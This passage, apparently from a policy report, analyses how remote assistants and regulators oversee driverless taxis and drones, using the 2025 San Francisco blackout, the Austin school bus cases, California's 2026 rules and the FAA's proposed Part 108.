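According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and assistant was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines.

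A car's question and the remote assistant's answer spend a total of half a second in transmission if the assistant is in the Philippines, and 0.3 seconds if the assistant is in the United States. Both delays are short compared with the time a person needs to look at a street and understand it. The car also brakes and swerves by itself, so it does not need an answer to avoid a collision.

Delay is a bigger problem when a person drives the car remotely. Tesla, which has run driverless taxis in Austin since June 2025, allows this as a last resort. Tesla told Markey in its own letter that its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it no faster than 10 mph. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, and not counting the person's reaction time, a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres between recording an image and receiving a command based on it.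 At 35 mph it would travel almost 5 metres.

When Tesla's staff drive a car remotely, they are supervisors in the full sense, because they can replace the car's decisions with their own. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

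Tesla allows remote driving so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. That might be useful in cases like one in Austin on 1 March 2026, when a Waymo taxi stopped sideways across a road while attempting a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer contacted Waymo, got into the car and drove it to a parking garage. This took less than three minutes, but the ambulance had to find another route. But a remote-driving function also gives intruders something to attack. Aurora left it out of its trucks and points out that outsiders therefore cannot drive them remotely either.

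### How many questions 70 people can answer

Waymo does not publish how long an assistant spends on a question. If the average is 30 seconds, 70 assistants can give 140 answers a minute, enough for each of 3,000 cars to get one about every 21 minutes.

Waymo has about 43 cars for each assistant, far more than the fan-out in experiments with drones and ground robots. It can manage this because its cars rarely need human help and any assistant with the right certificate can help any car. If each car needed an answer once an hour, the fleet would need 50 answers a minute, and the assistants would be busy 36% of the time.

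A shared pool of assistants works well as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose the traffic lights fail in an area with 600 cars, while the other 2,400 cars still need one answer an hour each. Those 2,400 use 40 answers a minute, which leaves 100 a minute for the cars in the blackout. If each of the 600 drives for 12 minutes between questions, together they need about 50 answers a minute and rarely have to queue.

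Now suppose each car drives for only three minutes before another dark traffic light prompts a question. The assistants can still give these cars only 100 answers a minute, so each car gets one every six minutes. It spends three of those minutes driving and three waiting. At any moment, about 300 cars are standing still, many of them at intersections.

Doubling the number of assistants would clear this queue. Halving the number of questions the software sends would very nearly clear it too, and Waymo would not have to find 70 trained people on a Saturday evening.

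### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

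Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. Waymo had detected dark traffic lights as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and assistants took longer to respond. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

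Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car. Waymo states that heavy traffic and other drivers' erratic behaviour, not just dark traffic lights, held cars up. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. This percentage does not show how long the cars were in the way, because a two-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to collect, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

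*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, holding up one transit vehicle for 41 minutes. A stationary Waymo also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four. The agency says that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

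Emergency dispatchers also had to queue on the telephone. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension prevented new trips but did not move the cars that were already stuck.

### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's changes

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. Koopman thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems. An earthquake could have left thousands of them blocking the roads.

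At a city hearing in March 2026 covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers said they had not stopped at once because their protocol was to take passengers to their destinations, and because the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had been too optimistic. These are fair reasons for finishing trips already under way, but weaker ones for accepting new trips after 5 p.m., when the queue was already growing.

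Missy Cummings, who added waiting time to the fan-out formula with Mitchell, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings and Koopman argue that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

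On the engineering scale for driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5, a level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that just pauses in a traffic lane while it waits, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Smith also noticed that some Waymos were blocking others. In such a jam, the order in which assistants answer the cars matters, because answering the second car doesn't help until the first has moved. An assistant who sees one car at a time cannot easily work out that order.

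Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic lights, so managers can act sooner. Managers can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask less often. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at such lights. Waymo told the city that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

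The alert supplies an overall view that no individual assistant had. Each assistant saw one dark intersection at a time through one car's cameras, and only the combined requests showed how large the problem was. The blackout setting should work for the next power cut, since it removes the requests that caused the queue. It will not help if a flood or an earthquake makes hundreds of cars send requests about something else. For that, a company needs spare staff or a rule for taking cars off the road early. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary.

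### The school bus in Austin

A quick answer can also be wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes what followed.

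An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

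The car's first response was correct, and it broke the law only after consulting a remote assistant. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". The traffic that kept passing the bus may have made it seem that nobody had to stop, or the signals may have been hard to see on the video, but both explanations are guesses.

The NTSB has not published a probable cause either. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the investigation now includes another Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a new federal inquiry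 in November 2026.

Waymo's main safeguard against bad advice is that the car can reject it. This works best when the software can check the advice independently. For example, if an assistant proposes a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But the car sent its question about the bus because its software could not confidently identify what was in view, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

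The software might still have given more weight to its own first judgement. Suppose it considers the signals 90% likely to be active, and assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. In the other 100 cases, they correctly answer "No" 98 times. Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 (about 16%) are wrong. An assistant who is right 98% of the time is therefore not reliable enough to send a car past a bus that is probably loading children.

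If two assistants made their mistakes independently, the chance that the signals were active despite two "No" answers would fall to about 0.4%. But both would see the same video, so a blurred or badly framed picture could mislead them both, much as the same radar interference may have misled two Patriot crews. The car could instead wait until its cameras show that the stop arms have folded in. This would take some time, but it would not depend on anyone's answer.

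### What an assistant can know

A remote assistant starts with no knowledge of the trip and has seconds to understand a street they may never have seen, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators could come in early to prepare. The rewind function partly makes up for this by letting the assistant see whether the bus has just stopped or has been parked there for an hour.

The wording of the question also directs the assistant's attention. An assistant who gets a yes-or-no question about a bus's signals is not asked whether children are crossing, or whether the car should wait in any case. In terms of Endsley's three levels, the assistant has to perceive the lights and understand what they mean, but is not asked to predict what happens next. The car's software has to do that, using an answer that may already be out of date.

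Waymo measures its assistants' performance by how often they are correct and how long they take. Both measures are reasonable, but they can conflict because rewinding the video takes time. A team working through a backlog is under even more pressure to skip rewinding. It is not publicly known whether assistants did so during the blackout.

The companies also organise the work differently. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility, another driverless vehicle company, work just under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo's assistants can log out when they are tired, and the system gives their tasks to someone else. None of the companies has published workload scores for its assistants, so outsiders cannot compare these arrangements. Even from average scores, they would learn little about an evening like 20 December, when the work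 suddenly increased.

### Whether advice amounts to authority

Waymo says its remote assistants only advise the car. The car's software makes every steering and braking decision and can reject a suggestion. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme's training, policies and daily operations, and confirmed that the programme met the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit is good evidence that the assistants do not drive the cars, but it does not establish how much their answers influence what the cars do.

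That influence depends on the question. Checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty has no effect on how the car drives. An assistant can also suggest a path around an obstacle, which the software can test and reject.

The assistant has more power when a car will not move until it has an answer. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that its cars wait for a response after asking for confirmation at a dark traffic light. This resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if the person approves. May Mobility's assistants can also approve driving choices outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

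The assistant in Michigan could change what the car did, since it stood still until the assistant answered and then drove on. But Waymo does not recognise this as a power to decide, and the assistant could not have ordered the car to stay where it was if the car had not requested help. So it is more accurate to say that assistants have authority over some decisions, when the car requests help, than that they have none.

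When an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certificate and requires retraining before they can return to live work. This may keep the assistant from repeating the error, but the assistant did not write the question, set the time pressure or design software that treats a single "No" as enough. If retraining were Waymo's only response to a wrong answer, the assistant would be close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After the blackout, Waymo also changed the questions.

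### Senator Markey's findings and the companies' replies

Senator Edward J. Markey sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* presents the results. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported on 31 March that Markey accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" and urged federal safety officials to investigate.

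All seven refused to disclose how often assistants help their cars. Waymo was the only one with assistants abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of them had no US driver's licence. Those in the Philippines need a licence that is valid there, and Waymo trains them in local American road rules. The companies' figures for delay varied widely:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
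|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | Not given | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | No |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But when staff only give advice, a few tenths of a second matter much less than how long a person takes to become free and study the scene. Tesla's gap in the table is the most worrying, because Tesla is the company whose staff can drive the cars remotely.

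The report also cites the school bus incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. This is its strongest point, because the car did follow a wrong answer. The two possible explanations it raises, that the assistant lacked a US licence or had received outdated images, both seem unlikely. The assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so an image a fraction of a second old would also have shown them out. Bringing all the assistants to the United States would probably not have prevented this mistake.

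The location of the staff still matters in other ways. Markey's office points out that assistants abroad may be subject to foreign laws on data and security. Republican Representative Buddy Carter separately asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo replies that it reserves the most complex tasks for its American team. Markey's office announced legislation on where assistants may work, their qualifications, delays and reporting.

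The companies gave several reasons for withholding the number of requests. Waymo called it a trade secret that would show competitors how quickly its engineering was improving. It also argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most questions before anyone answers. May Mobility wrote that companies count such events differently, so a comparison could mislead. Motional instead reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. These shares show that the mix of problems has changed, but not whether the total has gone down.

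A count of raw requests would exaggerate how much Waymo's cars depend on people, as Waymo says. But Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions that led to human input that changed a car's driving plan, which Markey had also requested. That proportion would avoid this problem because it leaves out the questions that the cars resolved alone.

Waymo's staffing sets an upper limit on how many answers its assistants can give. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 assistants working without a pause could give about 1.4 million answers a week. The fleet made about 400,000 paid trips and drove about 4 million miles a week, so the limit is at most 3.5 answers per trip, or one every 2.8 miles. If an answer takes only ten seconds, the limit is three times as high. The true figure must be well below the limit, since the assistants normally respond within seconds and so cannot be busy all the time. But it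 could be one answer per trip or one per hundred, and only the companies' own records would show which.

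## How police, fire services and regulators oversee driverless taxis

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi that had allegedly made an illegal U-turn. The car had no driver to ticket, so the officers had to contact the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025). In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire by Redwood City, and a Highway Patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to a press release by the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

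While a remote assistant can answer a car's question, police officers and firefighters depended on whoever answered the phone at the company. During the San Francisco blackout, the mayor personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

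Public bodies have since filled part of this gap, mostly by placing duties on the companies and rarely by giving officers control of a car.

### California's rules of 2026

Most of the new duties in California come from AB 1777, a 2024 law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) included them in regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main changes. The duties towards first responders and the new police power to issue notices took effect on 1 July.

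| Instrument | Who uses it | Who has to act | Does it act on the car itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Police officer | The company, which forwards it to the DMV | No |
| Phone line and voice link, answered within 30 seconds | Officer, firefighter or dispatcher | The company's remote staff | Only through the staff |
| Order to clear or avoid an area | Local emergency official | The company, which has two minutes to direct its fleet | Only through the company |
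| Manual override | Officer at the scene | The officer | Yes |
| Reports of crashes and immobilised cars | DMV | The company | No |
| Limits on fleet size, place, speed or hours | DMV | The company | Only through the company |

An officer who uses a driverless taxi's manual override briefly supervises the car. Companies must explain in advance how to use the override. But according to the Assembly's paper, the duty to help first responders with an override applies if the car has one, which suggests that not every car must have one.

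### Getting through to a car

Companies must keep the phone line open whenever their cars are on public roads. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires them to answer within 30 seconds and to let an officer standing next to a car reach remote staff just as fast through a voice device. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the car. Waymo's assistants do not follow a car between its requests for help, so that person has to work out its location and surroundings within seconds.

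Remote staff must also be able to immobilise the car, let the officer move it, or make it move as the officer directs. Because the regulation joins these abilities with "or", a company could argue that it only needs to be able to immobilise the car, which would not help a fire crew blocked by it.

A thirty-second wait for an answer is short when a taxi is standing still, but a taxi moving at 30 mph covers about 400 metres in that time. The officers on Interstate 280 could not have waited for an answer, and they could not have spoken into a device on the taxi from their cruisers.

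For larger emergencies, a local official can send the company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars. This closure is called an emergency geofence. Cars inside must leave, and no others may enter until the closure ends. The company has two minutes to instruct its fleet, though cars may take longer to leave. A car driving at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so some may enter the area after the official has closed it.

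Even so, a geofence saves the official a lot of work. Clearing 20 cars by phone would take a dispatcher an hour if each call took three minutes, while a geofence takes one message. But a company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide what an official needs to start sending these messages, so a fire department that waits until a wildfire to ask may not get it in time.

### Restricting a permit

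Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it rarely did. According to the Assembly's paper, it did so in two cases. One involved Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021 after small rounding errors shut down its driving system. The other involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

The DMV can now also reduce the number of cars, exclude certain roads or kinds of weather, shorten the hours of operation, or require a person in the car. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data on how it has dealt with the problem.

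A restriction, unlike an override, does not require an officer to notice a car and react. Companies must certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the conditions they are designed for. Once those conditions include a freeway ban, the software should keep every car off the freeway at all times.

### What the DMV learns from companies

The DMV can use these powers well only if it knows what the cars are doing. Police notices are one source, but they reach the DMV through the company. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to the company's address. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the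 incident as dangerous.

A company accused of a violation must pass the notice to the DMV itself, and can lose its permit if it fails to do so in time. But the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly's paper could not establish how they would check that a notice had arrived. The simplest remedy would be for officers to file the notice with the DMV when they give it to the company.

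Before 2026, the DMV knew of immobilised cars only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars of the same company were stuck with it. However, a stop counts only if somebody had to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 40 minutes while it waits for an assistant's answer, and then drives off, is not counted. In the San Francisco blackout, more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 of the 1,593 would have counted.

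Legislators also work with uncertain numbers. Cortese's office wrote that the blackout had stalled about 1,500 Waymos, but only 829 had been in the area. The office seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

California's oversight of Cruise is the clearest example of a regulator that had power over a company but lacked the facts. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in San Francisco to all hours. Within days, Cruise cars stopped at intersections and got in the way of emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles thought suspension was too drastic but had no milder power, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

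On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise showed DMV officials a video of the crash the next day. The DMV later said the video had ended before the dragging and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented safety information. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show officials the full video but had trouble with the internet connection, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

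Whichever account is right, the officials had no recording of their own. They could stop the whole fleet, but they had to ask its owner what one car had done. The 2026 regulations only partly fix this. Every car must have a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. But the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian after the collision, a period this minimum does not cover. Requiring data from the minute after a collision as well would cover the dragging.

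Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Cruise also paid federal penalties of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 for a false one.

### School buses in Austin

In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses recorded Waymo taxis passing while the buses were stopped for children. By late November 2025 the district had counted 19 such cases since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said it had updated its software. Local officials had no authority over the taxis, so the district asked Waymo to stop running near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem.

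Waymo declined. The district could not compel it, because a 2017 Texas law allows only the state, not local bodies, to regulate automated vehicles.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, was already investigating Waymo over a school bus in Atlanta when it asked the company about the Austin cases. In December Waymo recalled its software. In this kind of recall, the company reports the defect to NHTSA and sends its cars an update, so no car has to visit a workshop. Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, lists the December recall among six recalls of Waymo's fleet by the summer of 2026.

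The recall covered Waymo's cars everywhere, while the district had asked only for a pause in Austin at certain hours. But the recall would protect children only if the new software worked, whereas a pause would have protected those in Austin even if Waymo had misunderstood the fault. The following month, another Waymo there passed a school bus that was loading, after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Waymo had reason to resist a pause, since school hours overlap with times of high demand for rides. Still, pausing for a few weeks seems a modest burden, given that the district had video of the violations.

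Texas has since given a state agency some of the authority the district lacked. SB 2807, a 2025 law, requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before running driverless cars commercially. They must declare, among other things, that their cars can obey traffic law, record data, and reach a safe state if the driving system fails. They must also give first responders a plan for dealing with the cars. The department can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

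These rules require less in advance than California's, where a company must normally complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its cars are safe. Texas relies mainly on the company's own declarations and on its power to intervene later, so it is more important for the department to hear from the people who see failures first, such as the bus drivers in Austin.

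### NHTSA and blocked emergency vehicles

In July 2026 NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to keep their vehicles out of the way of ambulances and fire engines. It wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

NHTSA does not license taxi services and has no officers on the street. Its strongest power is to order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A recall suits a software fault, such as a car's failure to recognise a fire hose, better than a shortage of staff, because a car that waits for an assistant may be working as designed. A federal demand has the advantage of also applying in states that have no equivalent of California's 30-second rule.

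### Responsibility in British and German law

American states have mostly added duties to traffic laws written for human drivers, while Britain and Germany wrote laws that specify who takes the driver's place.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how each approved self-driving car drives itself. A person at the wheel cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when it gives due warning. A journey with nobody at the wheel requires a licensed operator to oversee the trip and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The regulator can fine these companies, order them to correct a fault, or suspend their approval.

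The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to falsify or withhold safety information. This directly addresses the kind of dispute that followed the Cruise crash, but the law can deter a company only if officials have some chance of finding out what it left out.

Since July 2021, German law has allowed driverless cars in approved areas if a technical supervisor is available. The supervisor must be a natural person who can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it constantly. If an approved manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must stop safely instead. The car's registered keeper, typically the company that runs the service, must make sure the supervisor's duties are carried out and insure the supervisor against liability.

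British and German law would both assign responsibility more clearly than American practice does in a case like the one in Austin in January 2026, when a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals. In Britain the companies would be held responsible first. In Germany the assistant's reply might well count as approving a manoeuvre, which the law treats as a human decision. That is more realistic than calling the reply mere advice, but the assistant could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for an error caused by a badly worded question. The insurance that the car's keeper must hold would cover the financial liability but would not remove that blame.

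The German law has been in force for more than five years, but the British Act still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the British government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### Fines from 2028

California's notices carry no fixed penalty. A human driver who keeps getting tickets pays fines and eventually loses their licence, but according to the Assembly's paper, it was unclear what the DMV would do with a notice, if anything.

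A newer law, SB 1246, was signed on 30 September 2026 and will add fines when it takes effect in July 2028. According to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, an article by San Francisco's county transportation authority, a court can fine a company up to $10,000 for each car that is still obstructing an emergency vehicle more than half an hour after officials have requested a technician. The maximum for other violations is $5,000.

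Cities and counties can bring these cases themselves and keep the money, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). They do not have to wait for the DMV, and they can demand the company's records by suing. The law also requires companies to warn local authorities when a failure affects the whole fleet, send technicians immediately when officials ask for them, and have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. Companies must also send the DMV quarterly data on response times and obstructions, which may capture some of the long stops that current reports omit.

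SFCTA writes that companies must let emergency officials shut down or move cars remotely. The official summary describes a narrower requirement, which covers commercial cars without a steering wheel or pedals. The company's remote staff must be able to put these cars in neutral, turn them off, or move them as an emergency official directs, so the official has to ask the staff to act.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter, requiring one remote worker for every three cars and technicians to respond within ten minutes, whatever the distance or traffic. Reason Foundation objected to both requirements in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* and wanted the state to see how the 2026 rules worked first. Waymo had about 43 cars per assistant in February 2026, so the ratio would have required about 14 times as many staff. The foundation was right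 that such a ratio ignores how often the cars need help. The summary of the final law mentions neither number and leaves response times to DMV guidelines.

Legislative staff also warned, in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), that the bill's definition of a fleetwide emergency could include incidents with only a few cars. Dispatchers, whom the law is meant to help, might then receive so many notifications that they would have less time for other work.

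### Whether notices and fines change a company's behaviour

In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman says that even a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company. Koopman sees some merit in the argument that keeping a tally of tickets may be enough to motivate a company, but thinks what matters is what happens as a result.

The larger fines in SB 1246 are also small relative to Waymo's revenue. If a Waymo trip costs $20 on average, a $10,000 fine equals the revenue from 500 trips, which the fleet completes in about 13 minutes at 400,000 paid trips a week. A fine could still matter if it came with bad publicity or involved many cars. A company can also prevent a whole class of fines with one software update, which a city cannot achieve by ticketing human drivers one at a time. Whether the company makes the update depends on how its cost compares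 with the expected fines.

The best evidence since July 2026 concerns permits. On 18 May, Waymos drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway service, and in June it filed a recall describing more than a dozen such incursions, as Potter reports. It resumed the service later in the year. The incidents on Highway 101 and Interstate 280 followed on 5 and 6 November, and the DMV imposed its freeway ban less than a week after the first.

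The ban got the cars off the freeways, but the notices have had no known effect so far. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo over the Interstate 280 incident, so its officers apparently did not issue a notice. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV gave KQED two reasons for the ban, which were the two November incidents and the failure of earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The DMV did not mention how many notices had been issued. Notices may still be useful, since they had existed for only four months and the DMV may use them in ways it does not publish.

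The same history also suggests that Waymo needed more than a stronger incentive. It had already lost its freeway revenue for part of the year and gone through a federal recall, and it must have wanted to avoid a second pause, but its software still failed to keep cars out of closed lanes. A fine would have made failure more expensive without showing whether the repair worked. The DMV's current condition is more useful because it requires Waymo to demonstrate that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the freeway. Its weakness is that most of the evidence will again come from Waymo.

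Notices would have more force if the DMV announced in advance how many would lead to a restriction, much as points on a licence lead to suspension. It would have to count them per mile driven. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026, the same distance as 16,000 people who each drive 13,000 miles a year. One notice a week for that fleet would equal one ticket per driver every 300 years, while the same rate for a company with 20 cars would be a reason to take them off the road.

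## Proposed US rules for drones without a pilot at the controls

US aviation officials have proposed rules for drones that fly too far away for their operators to see. Nobody would need a pilot's certificate or steer the aircraft by hand, and the operating company would be responsible for safety. This is a bigger change than the rules for driverless taxis, which mostly put a company in the place of the human driver.

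The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, published the proposal *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* in August 2025. It would add two parts to the federal aviation regulations. Part 108 would cover the flights, staff and aircraft, and Part 146 would cover the data services that help keep drones apart.

Neither part was in force in early December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that a White House office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July, and that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the final text was not public when the review began, so it may differ from the proposal.

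Under the current rules, Part 107, a certificated remote pilot is responsible for each flight and normally keeps the drone in sight. Flights beyond the pilot's sight need a waiver. Pilot Institute, a training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator with 20 waivers, which a single certificate could replace under the proposed rules, Part 108. Drones flown under Part 108 could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and would fly at or below 400 feet in areas the FAA had approved. Companies with smaller, lower-risk operations would need a permit, which for package delivery would cover up to 100 aircraft. Companies with riskier operations would need a certificate and would have to set up a training programme and a formal system for managing safety.

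### What a flight coordinator may do

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (for "beyond visual line of sight") describes two jobs. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security and makes sure staff have the training they need. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary.

Coordinators would use what the FAA calls simplified user interaction. The drone's own systems keep it stable and fly the route, even in bad weather or after an equipment failure. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the coordinator gives high-level commands through these systems and does not control the aircraft directly. For example, a coordinator might tell a drone to return to base but could not steer it there with a joystick.

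This is still supervisory control because the coordinator can change the drone's goal. Coordinators would have more authority than Waymo's remote assistants but less than Tesla's staff, who can take the controls.

The number of drones per coordinator would depend on the drone model and the operation. According to Pilot Institute, the manufacturer's manual would have to state this number, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case. Manufacturers have a reason to state a high number, because it makes their aircraft cheaper to run, and they could easily justify it with figures from ordinary days.

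Suppose a manual allows 20 drones per coordinator, and each drone needs two minutes of help once every ten flight hours. With all 20 in the air, the coordinator gets two requests an hour and is busy 7% of the time. If a sudden storm means every drone needs a decision at once, the coordinator has 40 minutes of work. The last drone waits 38 minutes, by which time a small battery may be empty. The ratio is safe only if the drones can land or turn back without an answer. Operators would already need procedures for drones that lose their communications link, and the same procedures could apply when a coordinator is too busy to reply.

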